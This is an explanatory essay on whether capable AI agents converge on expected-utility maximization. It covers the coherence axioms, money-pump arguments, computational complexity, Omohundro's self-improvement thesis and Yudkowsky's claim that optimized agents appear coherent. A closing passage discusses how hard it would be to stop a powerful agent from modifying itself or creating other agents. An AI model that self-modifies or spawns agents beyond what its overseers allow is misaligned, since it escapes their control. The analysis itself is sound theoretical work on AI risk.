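# The argument that capable agents approach expected-utility maximization as computational limits recede

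## Expected utility, coherence and limited computation

Expected-utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. According to the theory, an agent (any person, organization or machine that acts in pursuit of goals) should choose the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. No real agent always does this. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the main obstacle is limited computation, and that more capable AI systems will therefore come closer to doing so. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a version of this argument in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later developed another. If they are right, people can predict something about how very advanced systems will behave without knowing how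 they will be designed.

### Expected utility and its axioms

The philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from a bet on a fair coin that pays 10 pounds on heads and costs 4 pounds on tails. On average the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 pounds, and refusing it is worth nothing, so an agent that cares only about its average winnings should accept. Most agents care about other things too, which is why the theory uses utilities, numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome. Suppose the agent needs its last 4 pounds for the bus home and gives losing them a utility of −12, while winning has a utility of 10 and refusing a utility of 0. The expected utility of the bet is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1, and the agent should refuse. The general formula is

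$$EU(a) = \sum_{s \in S} Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

where *a* is an act, *S* is the set of ways the world might be, *Cr(s)* is the agent's credence in *s* (its degree of belief, expressed as a probability), and *U(s_a)* is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* and the world is in state *s*.

Agents do not come with utilities written on them. Theorists derive the numbers from preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, might be a 0.8 chance of getting wet and a 0.2 chance of staying dry. The derivation works if the preferences satisfy four axioms:

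- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B if the chance of C is high enough.
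- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy these four axioms, then there is some utility function and some set of credences for which the agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility. An agent is coherent when its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility and its beliefs satisfy the axioms of probability. The probability axioms rule out, for example, thinking "rain and wind" more likely than "rain".

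The theorem concerns an agent's choices and leaves open how the agent makes them. One agent might store its utilities and credences, use them to calculate each option's expected utility before every decision, and choose the option with the highest. Another might rely on habit, or on a trained network that does no such calculation, and still choose the same options. An agent is an as-if maximizer if its choices match those of an expected-utility maximizer, whatever happens inside it. Bales uses this weaker notion because it is enough for predicting behavior, though it invites the objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function.

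### What incoherence can cost

The usual case for the axioms is that agents who violate them lose out by their own standards. The Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which sets out Yudkowsky's version of the argument, illustrates this with taxi rides around the San Francisco Bay. An agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and it will pay 50 dollars for a ride to whichever city it prefers to the one it is in. Starting in Berkeley, it rides to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley. It has spent 150 dollars to return to where it began, and it may repeat the trip.

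An agent that prefers San Jose to San Francisco, San Francisco to Berkeley, and Berkeley to San Jose violates transitivity, which requires it to prefer San Jose to Berkeley. It is exploitable because it will accept a series of trades that are each attractive but together guarantee a loss. The round trip counts as a loss only because the agent also consistently prefers to keep its money, an assumption that Arbital states explicitly. The agent can lose money this way even if nobody is trying to swindle it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives an earlier version of the example with Memphis, New York and Chicago, and adds that other agents in an economy have an incentive to look for such irrationalities and take money from whoever has them.

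Bales finds exploitation arguments in the literature for three of the four axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence) but none for continuity. At least one philosopher disputes the argument for completeness when the agent is an AI. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some terrible outcome, and the same amount to avoid a 1 percent risk, a 0.01 percent risk or any smaller one. This may look odd, but the penny buys something the agent wants, so the agent has not been exploited into a sure loss. Avoiding exploitation therefore does not by itself require an agent to maximize expected utility. This gap probably does not defeat the argument, since theorists have formal models of orderly preference that do not assume continuity, but those models constrain the agent's behavior less.

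### Limited computation

Coherence also requires a lot of computation. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, gave the example of a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. A fully coherent agent has no uncertainty about matters of logic, including this digit, so the person would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

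In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term bounded rationality for decision-making by agents with limited time, memory and information. He wanted economists to study such agents instead of idealized ones that calculate perfectly. Much of his own work concerned agents that search only until they find an option that meets a preset standard.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian proposed a more demanding standard called bounded optimality. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its particular machine can run in its particular environment. By this standard, a chess program that quickly finds decent moves is better than one that would always find the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. The definition does not require an agent to satisfy the four axioms, so whether the best program for a limited machine makes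 coherent choices is a separate question.

How much a bigger machine helps depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. Comparing every pair among *n* items takes roughly *n*² steps. This is polynomial growth, meaning the number of steps rises no faster than some fixed power of *n*. An agent facing *n* yes-or-no decisions, each of which affects the value of the others, has 2^*n* possible plans. If it checks them all, each added decision doubles the work, which is exponential growth.

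| Size *n* | *n*² steps | 2^*n* steps | Time for 2^*n* steps at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 900 | about 1.1 billion | about 1 second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | about 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 40 trillion years |

If the work grows as *n*², a machine a thousand times faster can handle a problem about 32 times as large in the same time, but if the work grows as 2^*n*, it can handle only about ten more decisions. Computer scientists therefore treat a problem as manageable if the work grows polynomially, and call it intractable if the work grows faster than any polynomial, which puts large cases out of reach. This division is rough. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that a method taking 1.00000001^*n* steps would be far quicker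 in practice than one taking *n*^10000, but observes that the division has matched practical experience often enough for theorists to rely on it.

Many planning problems have solutions that are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Anyone can check a finished jigsaw puzzle at a glance, but assembling it can take days. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Examples include finding the shortest tour of a list of cities and satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true.

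Whether NP-hard problems are intractable depends on whether P = NP. Nearly all specialists assume that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time. If P = NP, polynomial-time methods exist for every problem in NP. The question was still open on November 24, 2026, when Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent.

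A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, takes fully exponential time. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*), which is less than exponential but still outgrows every polynomial. The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. But many published results on the difficulty of particular problems relied on the hypothesis, so it is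 worth tracking which claims about hardness are theorems and which are conjectures.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. For some NP-hard problems, including satisfiability, known methods quickly solve many of the cases people care about, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. And an agent may not need the best answer. An approximation algorithm is a fast procedure guaranteed to come within a fixed factor of the best possible result. For example, suppose a city wants to post as few guards as possible at street corners so that every street has a guard on at least one end. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, but a simple, fast algorithm never uses more than twice the minimum.

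Approximation also has limits, which became clearer in October 2026, when OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is that, for a certain family of simple equations, it is NP-hard to find a solution that satisfies even 1 percent of them when some solution satisfies 99 percent. Aaronson explains that the result implies it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation technique on a range of optimization problems. Whether a limited agent can get close to the ideal therefore depends on the problem.

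### The argument and three readings of its conclusion

The argument that capable agents approach expected-utility maximization has four steps:

1. Departures from coherence cost an agent things it wants.
2. Present agents depart from coherence mainly because avoiding the departures takes too much computation.
3. Computing power, algorithms and optimization pressure keep growing.
4. So the departures shrink.

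Optimization pressure is whatever makes a system more capable, whether it comes from designers, training, selection or the agent itself. Omohundro puts most weight on the agent. He argues that markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting, whereas an AI that can redesign itself would look for every possible weakness and repair each one unless doing so would take too many resources. In his account, the limit of this process is a rational economic agent. In Arbital's account, the pressure can come from any source. Programmers who notice their system wasting 150 dollars on taxis will want to fix it, and a training process that rewards good results will tend to remove the wasteful behavior even if nobody involved knows the axioms.

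Both writers give the least support to the claim that computation is the main obstacle to coherence, and much of the argument depends on it. More computing power would not by itself help an agent whose incoherence comes from conflicting goals, or from a training process that never penalized incoherence. Even where computation is the obstacle, growth in computing power closes the gap only if the computation required for coherence does not grow faster than the computing power available. Requirements like those in the right-hand columns of the table would grow faster.

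How serious these difficulties are depends on the argument's exact conclusion, and its defenders and critics often have different conclusions in mind. The strongest version is that sufficiently capable agents will choose exactly as expected-utility maximizers would in every situation. Intractability is a bigger problem for this version than for weaker ones. Saying that agents only behave as if they maximize expected utility does not obviously avoid the problem, because an agent whose choices always match the ideal must still have some way of finding those choices.

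A more modest claim is that agents will approximate expected-utility maximization as closely as their resources allow. Bales suggests weakening the argument in this direction, and adds that the resemblance might hold only in situations an agent is likely to meet, or in those where others are likely to exploit it. The modest claim holds only if good approximations exist and if getting closer to the ideal is worth the resources, which an agent could instead use to learn more about the world.

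Arbital grants that no agent with limited resources can be perfectly coherent, but argues that a more capable agent can find and remove any incoherence that humans can predict in advance and that does enough damage to be worth noticing. On this reading, an advanced agent may have any number of incoherences, provided that a weaker observer cannot identify them beforehand. Similarly, a club chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's mistakes, though a strong chess program would find them at once. Proofs that exact maximization is intractable do little to weaken this claim. Evidence against it would be an advanced agent that kept paying for its taxi rides after people had predicted that it would.

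## Omohundro's case that more computation brings agents closer to full rationality

Omohundro developed his argument in papers and talks between 2007 and 2014. He first argued that AI systems that can rewrite themselves become expected-utility maximizers, and mentioned limits on computation only as a qualification. From 2011 he focused on those limits, asking what the best possible agent is on a machine with too little computing power for a fully rational one. He calls an agent "fully rational" if it always takes the action with the highest expected utility, however much computation it takes to find that action.

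### Convergence through self-improvement

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of economics. On this account, a system could begin as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem prover, and repeated self-repair would still move it toward the same small class of designs.

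Von Neumann and his successors began with axioms that they thought a rational agent should accept. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, conceded that an AI that developed in some complicated way might not obey any such axioms, and argued instead from what an agent loses by violating them. He defined a vulnerability as anything that uses up an agent's resources (space, time, matter or usable energy) with no benefit by the agent's own standards. Circular preferences are one example. Another is accepting a set of bets from a bookmaker that together lose money however the roulette wheel spins. Omohundro's theorem is that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximizer. Bales found no exploitation argument for continuity, so the theorem probably needs that axiom, or something like it, as a separate assumption.

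Omohundro illustrated the advantage of self-improvement over evolution with a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival. The bird flew into the bumper for hours, then came back every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed this behavior only if the bird's ancestors had lived among such bumpers, whereas a self-improving system could remove it in advance.

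The theorem concerns only behavior, so by itself it would show only that the system acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Omohundro expected the machine to actually contain a utility function and a set of probabilities, stored separately. In his 2008 talk, he reasoned that a system that expects to rewrite itself again will want its later versions to serve its present goals, so it has reason to write those goals down clearly instead of leaving them implicit in an algorithm. This is a good reason to make goals explicit, but a weaker reason to express them as a utility function, since a list of rules and priorities can be explicit too. In the same talk, he observed that a system is often irrational as a whole because two or more individually rational parts conflict, a problem that more computing power alone would not fix.

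Omohundro held that a system will remove its irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources, so the system needs a way to judge whether it would. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, treated this as another economic decision. A system can think about what to do, or think about how to think about it, and so on, but at some point acting has a higher expected utility than further thought. Similarly, it should divide its memory among its parts so that a little more memory would be equally useful in each. These conditions describe the best use of resources but not how to find it, and estimating the value of another second of thought also takes thought.

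The closest the talk comes to a formal guarantee is a 2002 result by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. He described a single algorithm that, on large enough inputs, takes at most five times as long as the fastest algorithm for any well-defined problem. It spends almost all its time running the best method found so far, and the rest searching for a proof that some other method is better. Omohundro acknowledged that the result is not directly practical. Hutter's algorithm also still takes exponential time on a problem if the fastest method does.

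### Why designers would want consistent systems

Omohundro's *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013) identified a second pressure toward rationality, which does not require a system to modify itself. Military and economic competition is driving people to build autonomous systems, and designers will want those systems to act approximately rationally.

Omohundro's *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013) uses Iron Dome, the Israeli missile-defense system, as its example. The system's designers might begin with the goal of preventing harm from incoming missiles, but this goal alone does not determine what the control system should do. Interceptions sometimes fail, and several missiles can arrive at once. Each interception uses two interceptors that cost $50,000 apiece, while the incoming missile may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be about to land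 in an empty field. The control system therefore has to weigh the expected harm from each missile against the expected cost of stopping it.

As an invented example, suppose that an interception works 90 percent of the time and that a missile has a 10 percent chance of doing harm that the designers value at $2 million. Firing prevents 0.9 × 0.1 × $2,000,000 = $180,000 of expected harm and costs $100,000, so the system should fire. If the chance of harm is only 1 percent, firing prevents $18,000 of expected harm, so the system should not fire.

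An inconsistent system might use two interceptors in the north to prevent $80,000 of expected harm, but let a missile through in the south when firing two would have prevented $300,000. Using the same two interceptors in the south instead would prevent $220,000 more expected harm. Designers who notice this will correct it, and once they have corrected every such case, the system acts as if it applies one scale of value everywhere. Omohundro relies here on a result from economics that an agent must sometimes behave inconsistently if no utility function can model its choices.

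The example makes a convincing case that designers would want consistency when they know their aims and can put the costs on a common scale. It is less convincing for general-purpose systems, whose designers may disagree about the aims or have inconsistent ones. Even designers who want consistency may lack the computation to achieve it, as Omohundro's formula shows.

### The formula for the rational action

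Omohundro divides an agent's life into *N* moments. At each moment *t*, the agent receives a sensation *S_t* and then takes an action *A_t*. The rational action is

$$A_t^R=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\sum_{s}U(s)\,P(s\mid h,a,r)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *A_t^R* is the rational action at moment *t*, given everything the agent has sensed and done so far.
- "argmax" picks out the action *a* that makes the quantity after it as large as possible.
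- *s* is a whole lifetime of sensations, from *S_1* to *S_N*. The sum runs over every lifetime that begins with the sensations the agent has already received.
- *U(s)* is the utility of that lifetime.
- *P* is the probability that the agent assigned, before its life began, to that lifetime if it takes the listed actions: first *h*, the actions it has already taken, then *a*, then *r*, the actions it will take at later moments.

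This is the expected-utility formula applied to the agent's whole life. The agent needs no separate learning procedure, because *P* covers the sensations it has already received, and holding those fixed while comparing possible futures has the same effect as updating its beliefs on the evidence. The later actions in the formula are also rational, so to choose an action now, the agent must work out what it would do at every later moment, after every sequence of sensations it might have received by then.

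That is why the calculation takes so long. With *S* possible sensations and *A* possible actions at each moment, a life of *N* moments has *S^N* possible sequences of sensations and *A^N* of actions. Checking each combination takes about *N* steps, so checking them all takes on the order of *N*·*S^N*·*A^N* steps. If an agent has two possible sensations and two possible actions, a machine that performs a billion steps per second would need about a hundredth of a second to plan a life of 10 moments, about 6 hours for 20 moments, and about 1,100 years for 30. A machine a thousand times faster could plan only about five moments further.

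These figures are for the most direct method, and Omohundro does not prove that every method is as slow. Some environments are so simple that a short rule gives the rational action at once. But he concludes that in most environments, agents can only approximate full rationality.

### Rationally shaped minds

An agent can fall short of full rationality in countless ways, such as wanting to be wrong about the world or to destroy its own resources. Omohundro (2011), in *Talk at Monash University, Australia*, argued that such cases do not matter in practice. Every agent we care about has been shaped for a purpose, he argued, so real agents are "not arbitrarily irrational". Evolution shapes organisms to survive and replicate, economies shape corporations to make profits, and AI researchers shape their systems to behave in useful ways.

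His model of this process, the rationally shaped mind, has two parts. The shaper is a fully rational agent with a utility function *U* and probabilities *P*. The shaped mind is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each sensation moves it from one state to another by a fixed rule, and its current state determines its action. The shaper looks through a class *C*, which contains all the automata that fit within given limits on memory, time and anything else, and picks the automaton *M* that achieves

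$$\underset{M\in C}{\operatorname{argmax}}\sum_{s}U(s)\,P(s\mid A^M)$$

where *A^M* is the sequence of actions that *M* takes over its life, and the sum runs over every possible lifetime of sensations *s*. The earlier formula chose an action at every moment of the agent's life. This one makes a single choice in advance, among whole programs. The result is close to Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality.

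When resources *C* grow, every automaton that was available before is still available, so the highest expected utility cannot fall. But that expected utility is calculated from the shaper's *U* and *P*, and the automaton need not have a utility function or beliefs of its own. The model therefore does not establish whether the automaton's choices come closer to satisfying the axioms as its resources grow.

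### From reflexes to full rationality

Omohundro holds that as resources grow, the architecture of the best automaton progresses from constant action to stimulus-response, simple learning, episodic memory, deliberation, meta-reasoning, self-improvement and finally full rationality. His 2011 slides give examples of most of these architectures.

With almost no computation, an agent can only repeat one action. Omohundro's example is a line with food at the left end and electric shocks at the right, where the agent does best by always moving left. With slightly more computation, an agent can react to what it senses at the moment. In a second example, the food is at the center of a grid, the shocks are around the edge, and the agent can sense whether it is to the left or right of the center and whether it is above or below it. The best rule is to move sideways until level with the center and then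 up or down, which requires no memory. Both solutions can be confirmed as optimal by inspection.

Learning becomes useful when the shaper is uncertain about something the agent can discover and the agent has enough memory to keep track of what it finds. For example, a gambler facing two levers that pay out with unknown probabilities should try both for a while, then stay with the one that seems better. A proven solution to this kind of problem gives each lever a score, called a Gittins index, that reflects both the lever's record and the value of learning more about it. The gambler always pulls the lever with the higher score. The proof assumes that later payouts count for steadily less than earlier ones, but the slides omit this condition and define utility as the total payout.

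Omohundro gives less support for the next stages. He includes episodic memory, the storage of particular past experiences, in the series but gives no example of it. For deliberation, he imagines an agent that could be in any of many complicated environments and lacks the memory to store the right responses for all of them. The shaper gives it a compressed description of each environment. The agent finds out which one it is in and works out its responses from that description, which uses less memory but takes more time. This argument is sensible, but Omohundro does not calculate how little memory or how much time an agent must have before reasoning is the better choice.

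Meta-reasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning. The slides list uses for it, such as managing time and choosing what to train on, but describe no environment in which a meta-reasoning agent would be the best choice. According to the slides, no self-improving system exists yet, every limited AI will want to become one, and fully rational systems have no need to. The final stage follows from the definitions, because once *C* contains an automaton that always takes the rational action, no other automaton can score higher.

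Omohundro therefore derives the first three stages and the last, but only sketches the four between them. Even the worked examples prove only that a particular architecture is best in a particular environment. Each example uses a different environment, so none follows a single agent through the stages as its resources grow.

The environment also determines how much computing power is worth adding. In Omohundro's model, if resources have a cost, the shaper should stop adding them when the next addition would cost more than it gains. More computing power leads to a more elaborate agent only where the added complexity helps with the task. The bacterium *E. coli* has only 4,377 genes and lives by the billions in the human gut. On the line with food at one end, an agent that always moves left is already fully rational.

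### Whether the best small program resembles the ideal

To conclude that limited agents approach expected-utility maximization, one must also assume that the best program for a limited machine behaves like a slightly inaccurate copy of the ideal. Omohundro's 2007 talk at Stanford gives a reason to doubt this assumption. He compared the size and average running time of programs that do the same job, such as sorting a list. A programmer can compress the program, which makes it slower, or enlarge it by storing the answers to common inputs, which makes it faster. At the extreme, the program becomes one huge table of answers and calculates nothing. The best design therefore depends on which resource is scarce, so a table may suit a machine with plenty of memory and little time, while a calculation may suit one with the opposite limits.

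A table can still give the answers that an expected-utility maximizer would give, so this difference in design does not settle whether the choices are coherent. A small example shows that they need not be. Suppose the shaper values three items, A, B and C, at 3, 2 and 1. The agent repeatedly chooses between two items, and its machine is so limited that it can only always take the item on the left or always take the item on the right. The pairs appear as follows:

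| Left | Right | How often | Item taken by "always left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 49% | A |
| B | C | 49% | B |
| C | A | 2% | C |

"Always left" earns 0.49 × 3 + 0.49 × 2 + 0.02 × 1 = 2.47 on average, and "always right" earns 1.53. A fully rational shaper will pick "always left". The resulting agent takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a circular preference. One could describe the agent as a coherent maximizer that likes things on the left, but then it maximizes something its shaper does not care about.

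More computation helps in this case. A machine that could recognize the third pair would take A there, which raises the average to 2.51 and removes the circle, as Omohundro's argument predicts. But the shaper will choose the larger machine only if the gain of 0.04 exceeds the value of the extra resources it requires. Larger problems may also contain far more rare cases than any machine can cover. The economist Modibo Camara has proved that good approximations to expected-utility maximization can violate the axioms.

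### The convergence conjecture

The model of the rationally shaped mind assumes a fully rational shaper, but a self-improving agent must shape itself with its own limited resources. Omohundro conjectures that as minds improve themselves, they will settle into "good approximations" of the best mind their computing resources permit. Three years later, in *Positive Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2014) stated that systems converge on the optimally rational system for their resources, and that new resources allow greater rationality. The 2014 slides omit the terms "conjecture" and "good approximations", although they contain no proof.

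A proof would have to account for the number of possible designs an agent must search. Take an automaton with 10 internal states, two possible sensations and two possible actions. Its rule for changing state has 20 entries with 10 options each, and its rule for acting has 10 entries with two options each, which gives about 10^23 possible designs. An agent with the resources of such an automaton could not compare them all. It could try small changes to itself and keep the ones that help, but it might get stuck with a design that no small change improves, when a very different one would work much better.

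Evolution searches in roughly this way. It has no foresight, yet it produced brains, so a process does not have to be rational to produce capable agents. But it also produced the bird that attacked the bumper. A self-improving agent that can reason about its own design should avoid some of evolution's mistakes. How many it avoids depends on how well it reasons at the start, and any flaw in that reasoning can also affect its search for flaws.

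The conjecture is hard to test because Omohundro does not specify how close a "good" approximation must be or how long convergence should take. An agent that fixes the flaws it can find and then stops might satisfy a loose reading of the conjecture and still be far from the best program for its machine.

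## Yudkowsky's case that optimized agents will look coherent to us

In a 2015 Arbital article, Yudkowsky argues only that people will be unable to predict any specific way in which a highly optimized agent will be incoherent. He is comparing the agent with the people observing it, whereas Omohundro compared a limited agent with the best program its machine could run.

### From waste to apparent coherence

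The argument starts from the link between incoherence and waste. One strategy dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. For the taxi passenger who pays to travel in a circle, staying put dominates, because it leaves the passenger in the same city with more money. Yudkowsky's other main example concerns the independence axiom. It simplifies a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, in which people make two choices:

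| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1 million dollars for certain | 90% chance of 5 million dollars |
| Second choice | 10% chance of 1 million dollars | 9% chance of 5 million dollars |

Most people take A in the first choice and B in the second. No utility function fits both answers. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, then taking A in the first choice means the utility of 1 million dollars is more than 0.9 times the utility of 5 million. Dividing both sides by ten shows that A also has the higher expected utility in the second choice.

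To turn this into a loss, suppose that a switch, initially set to A, determines which option the agent gets in the second choice. The agent can win only if a ten-sided die comes up 9, and under option B it must then also succeed on a second roll. The agent pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the die does not come up 9, the agent wins nothing and has wasted its penny. If it does, the agent faces the first choice, so it pays another penny to move the switch back to A. Either way, the agent would have done better to leave the switch alone.

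The agent loses money only because it decides again after the first roll. It could save its first penny by foreseeing that it would move the switch back, or its second by sticking to its original plan. Either habit prevents the waste without changing the agent's answers to the original two questions, so an agent can stop its dominated behavior and still have the incoherent preferences behind it.

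The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a similar point about completeness in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He denies that any theorem proves what supporters of the argument often claim, that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. The representation theorems show that agents who satisfy the axioms act as maximizers, but not what happens to agents who violate them. For example, an agent with incomplete preferences might have no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, even with 10 dollars added to the Rome trip. It could then swap Rome plus 10 dollars for Oslo, and Oslo for Rome alone, and end up 10 dollars poorer. But it can avoid this loss and keep its incomplete preferences by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up.

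Yudkowsky next argues that strong and general optimization pressure removes dominated behavior when finding a better alternative takes little computation. Even an agent with a jumble of shifting drives may notice that it has spent 150 dollars on taxis and ended up back in Berkeley, and try to do things differently. It needs almost no computation to discover that it could have stayed in Berkeley, but it might need an enormous amount to discover that its delivery route through 100 towns is longer than necessary. The argument therefore implies that the agent will stop taking the taxi rides, but not that it will shorten its delivery route.

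If a person can work out beforehand that an agent will waste its money, a more capable agent should be able to work it out too. If the waste is large enough for people to care about, it is probably also large enough to be worth the agent's effort to prevent. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* adds that a powerful machine might still go in circles where avoiding them is too hard to compute, but that people would not notice those circles either. The same agent could therefore look coherent to a person and incoherent to a stronger machine.

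Katja Grace's 2021 version of the argument, written for the research group AI Impacts, puts more weight on the effort that improvement takes. In her version, advanced AI will become more coherent until further improvement is no longer worth the effort, and by then it will probably be coherent enough that humans cannot anticipate its remaining inconsistencies. This isn't guaranteed, because improvement could stop being worthwhile while people can still foresee some of the inconsistencies.

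### An incoherence that survives

Yudkowsky gives an example of an incoherence that even an advanced agent would keep. In it, A is a theorem and B is a lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove A. The probability of "A and B" cannot be higher than the probability of A. But an agent asked about A alone may not think of B. If it is then asked about "A and B", the mention of B gives it a way to prove A, and it may assign "A and B" a higher probability than it gave A.

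For example, let A be "8,051 is not a prime number" and B be "8,051 = 90² − 7²". An agent in a hurry might give A a probability of 70 percent, since most odd numbers of that size are not prime. When it hears "A and B", it checks the subtraction, remembers that a difference of two squares always factors, finds that 8,051 = 83 × 97, and raises its probability for "A and B" to close to 100 percent. The agent has received no new evidence about the outside world, and it never rated "A and B" above A at any single moment. But someone who bought a bet paying one dollar if A is true from the agent for 70 cents, then sold the agent a bet paying one dollar if "A and B" is true for 99 cents, would be sure to make at least 29 cents.

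To prevent this, the agent would have to look for every helpful lemma before answering any question, which no limited agent can do. Yudkowsky therefore considers two weaker notions of coherence that an advanced agent might satisfy.

Yudkowsky's claim has two versions. The first says that there is some bounded form of Bayesian rationality, a set of rules for probabilities and decisions that allows for uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Advanced agents will appear to follow these rules strictly because they will have removed every departure that humans can understand. The second says that humans will be unable to predict any large violation specifically and in advance. Yudkowsky finds the bounded rules quite plausible, but in 2015 nobody could say what they were. He therefore advises resting practical conclusions on unpredictability, which requires no theory of what the agent is doing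 instead of maximizing expected utility.

### Attempts to define bounded rationality

A year later, *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a theory of bounded rationality for beliefs. They imagined a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and its price is the agent's probability for that statement. Meanwhile, a slow process proves one theorem after another. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. If an agent kept pricing "A and B" above A in a pattern that a fast program could spot, a trader could keep selling shares in "A and B" and buying shares in A forever, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making that kind of mistake. Garrabrant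 and colleagues proved that its prices settle into coherent probabilities in the limit, and that it can learn to trust a series of theorems long before the slow process proves them. However, these guarantees concern the long run, and the agent may still make many such errors at any given time. The paper's algorithm is also far too slow to use.

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended this approach from beliefs to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and can consult many "hypotheses", which are fast methods for recommending an option and predicting its reward. To count as rational, the agent must not keep overestimating what it will earn. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects to get, the agent must test it repeatedly, and must follow it if the predictions hold up. The paper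 proves that such agents learn to value some bets at their average payoff even when they cannot calculate the outcome. For example, if the digits of π look random to every fast method, the agent will learn that a bet paying 10 dollars when a remote digit is 7 is worth about one dollar. This deals with Savage's problem of the remote digit without requiring the agent to compute it. But the agent learns by trial over an unlimited series of decisions, so the theory offers little guidance for a decision the agent faces only once.

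Both theories show that a precise standard for limited agents is possible, but neither proves that optimization pressure will produce agents that meet it, or specifies how coherent such an agent must be by a particular date. Yudkowsky's reason for relying on unpredictability therefore still holds.

The claim that people cannot predict a more capable agent's incoherence has a problem, because some questions are much easier to set than to answer. Anyone with a computer can multiply two 500-digit primes, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. Suppose a person multiplies two such primes, the smaller of which ends in 7, and shows a very capable agent only the product. The person asks how likely it is that the smaller prime ends in 7. The agent should say about 25 percent, since a prime of that length must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.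 The person then names the two primes and asks how likely it is that the smaller prime ends in 7 and that the number is their product. The agent can check the multiplication, so it will answer almost 100 percent. A conjunction cannot be more probable than one of its parts, so the person has predicted a large violation of probability theory that a much stronger agent could not have prevented.

The agent can avoid losing money by refusing to bet against people who may already know the answer. The example therefore contradicts the claim that humans won't be able to predict any large violation, but does little to weaken the claim about damaging violations.

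### How much optimization to expect

The argument applies only to agents that have been under strong and general optimization pressure. In a supporting article, *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and a co-editor with the username alexei give two reasons, either of which would be enough, to expect this of any AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival. The practical ways of building such an agent involve a lot of optimization, and an agent that powerful would then optimize itself.

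To avoid both, developers would have to build a powerful agent by running known algorithms on a lot of computing power, then somehow prevent it from modifying itself or creating other agents. Yudkowsky and alexei think the second part would be harder, because it requires more control over the agent.

Yudkowsky gave the premise a probability of 75 percent. If the rest of the argument were 90 percent likely to succeed given the premise, the whole argument would have only about a 68 percent chance of succeeding. The 75 percent figure is hard to interpret, however. The AI researcher Rohin Shah said that on a natural reading he would have put the premise's probability above 95 percent, since nobody builds a powerful agent by accident, but that he did not understand what "optimized" meant. Known algorithms have often been refined for decades, yet Yudkowsky treats an agent built from them as a possible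 exception.

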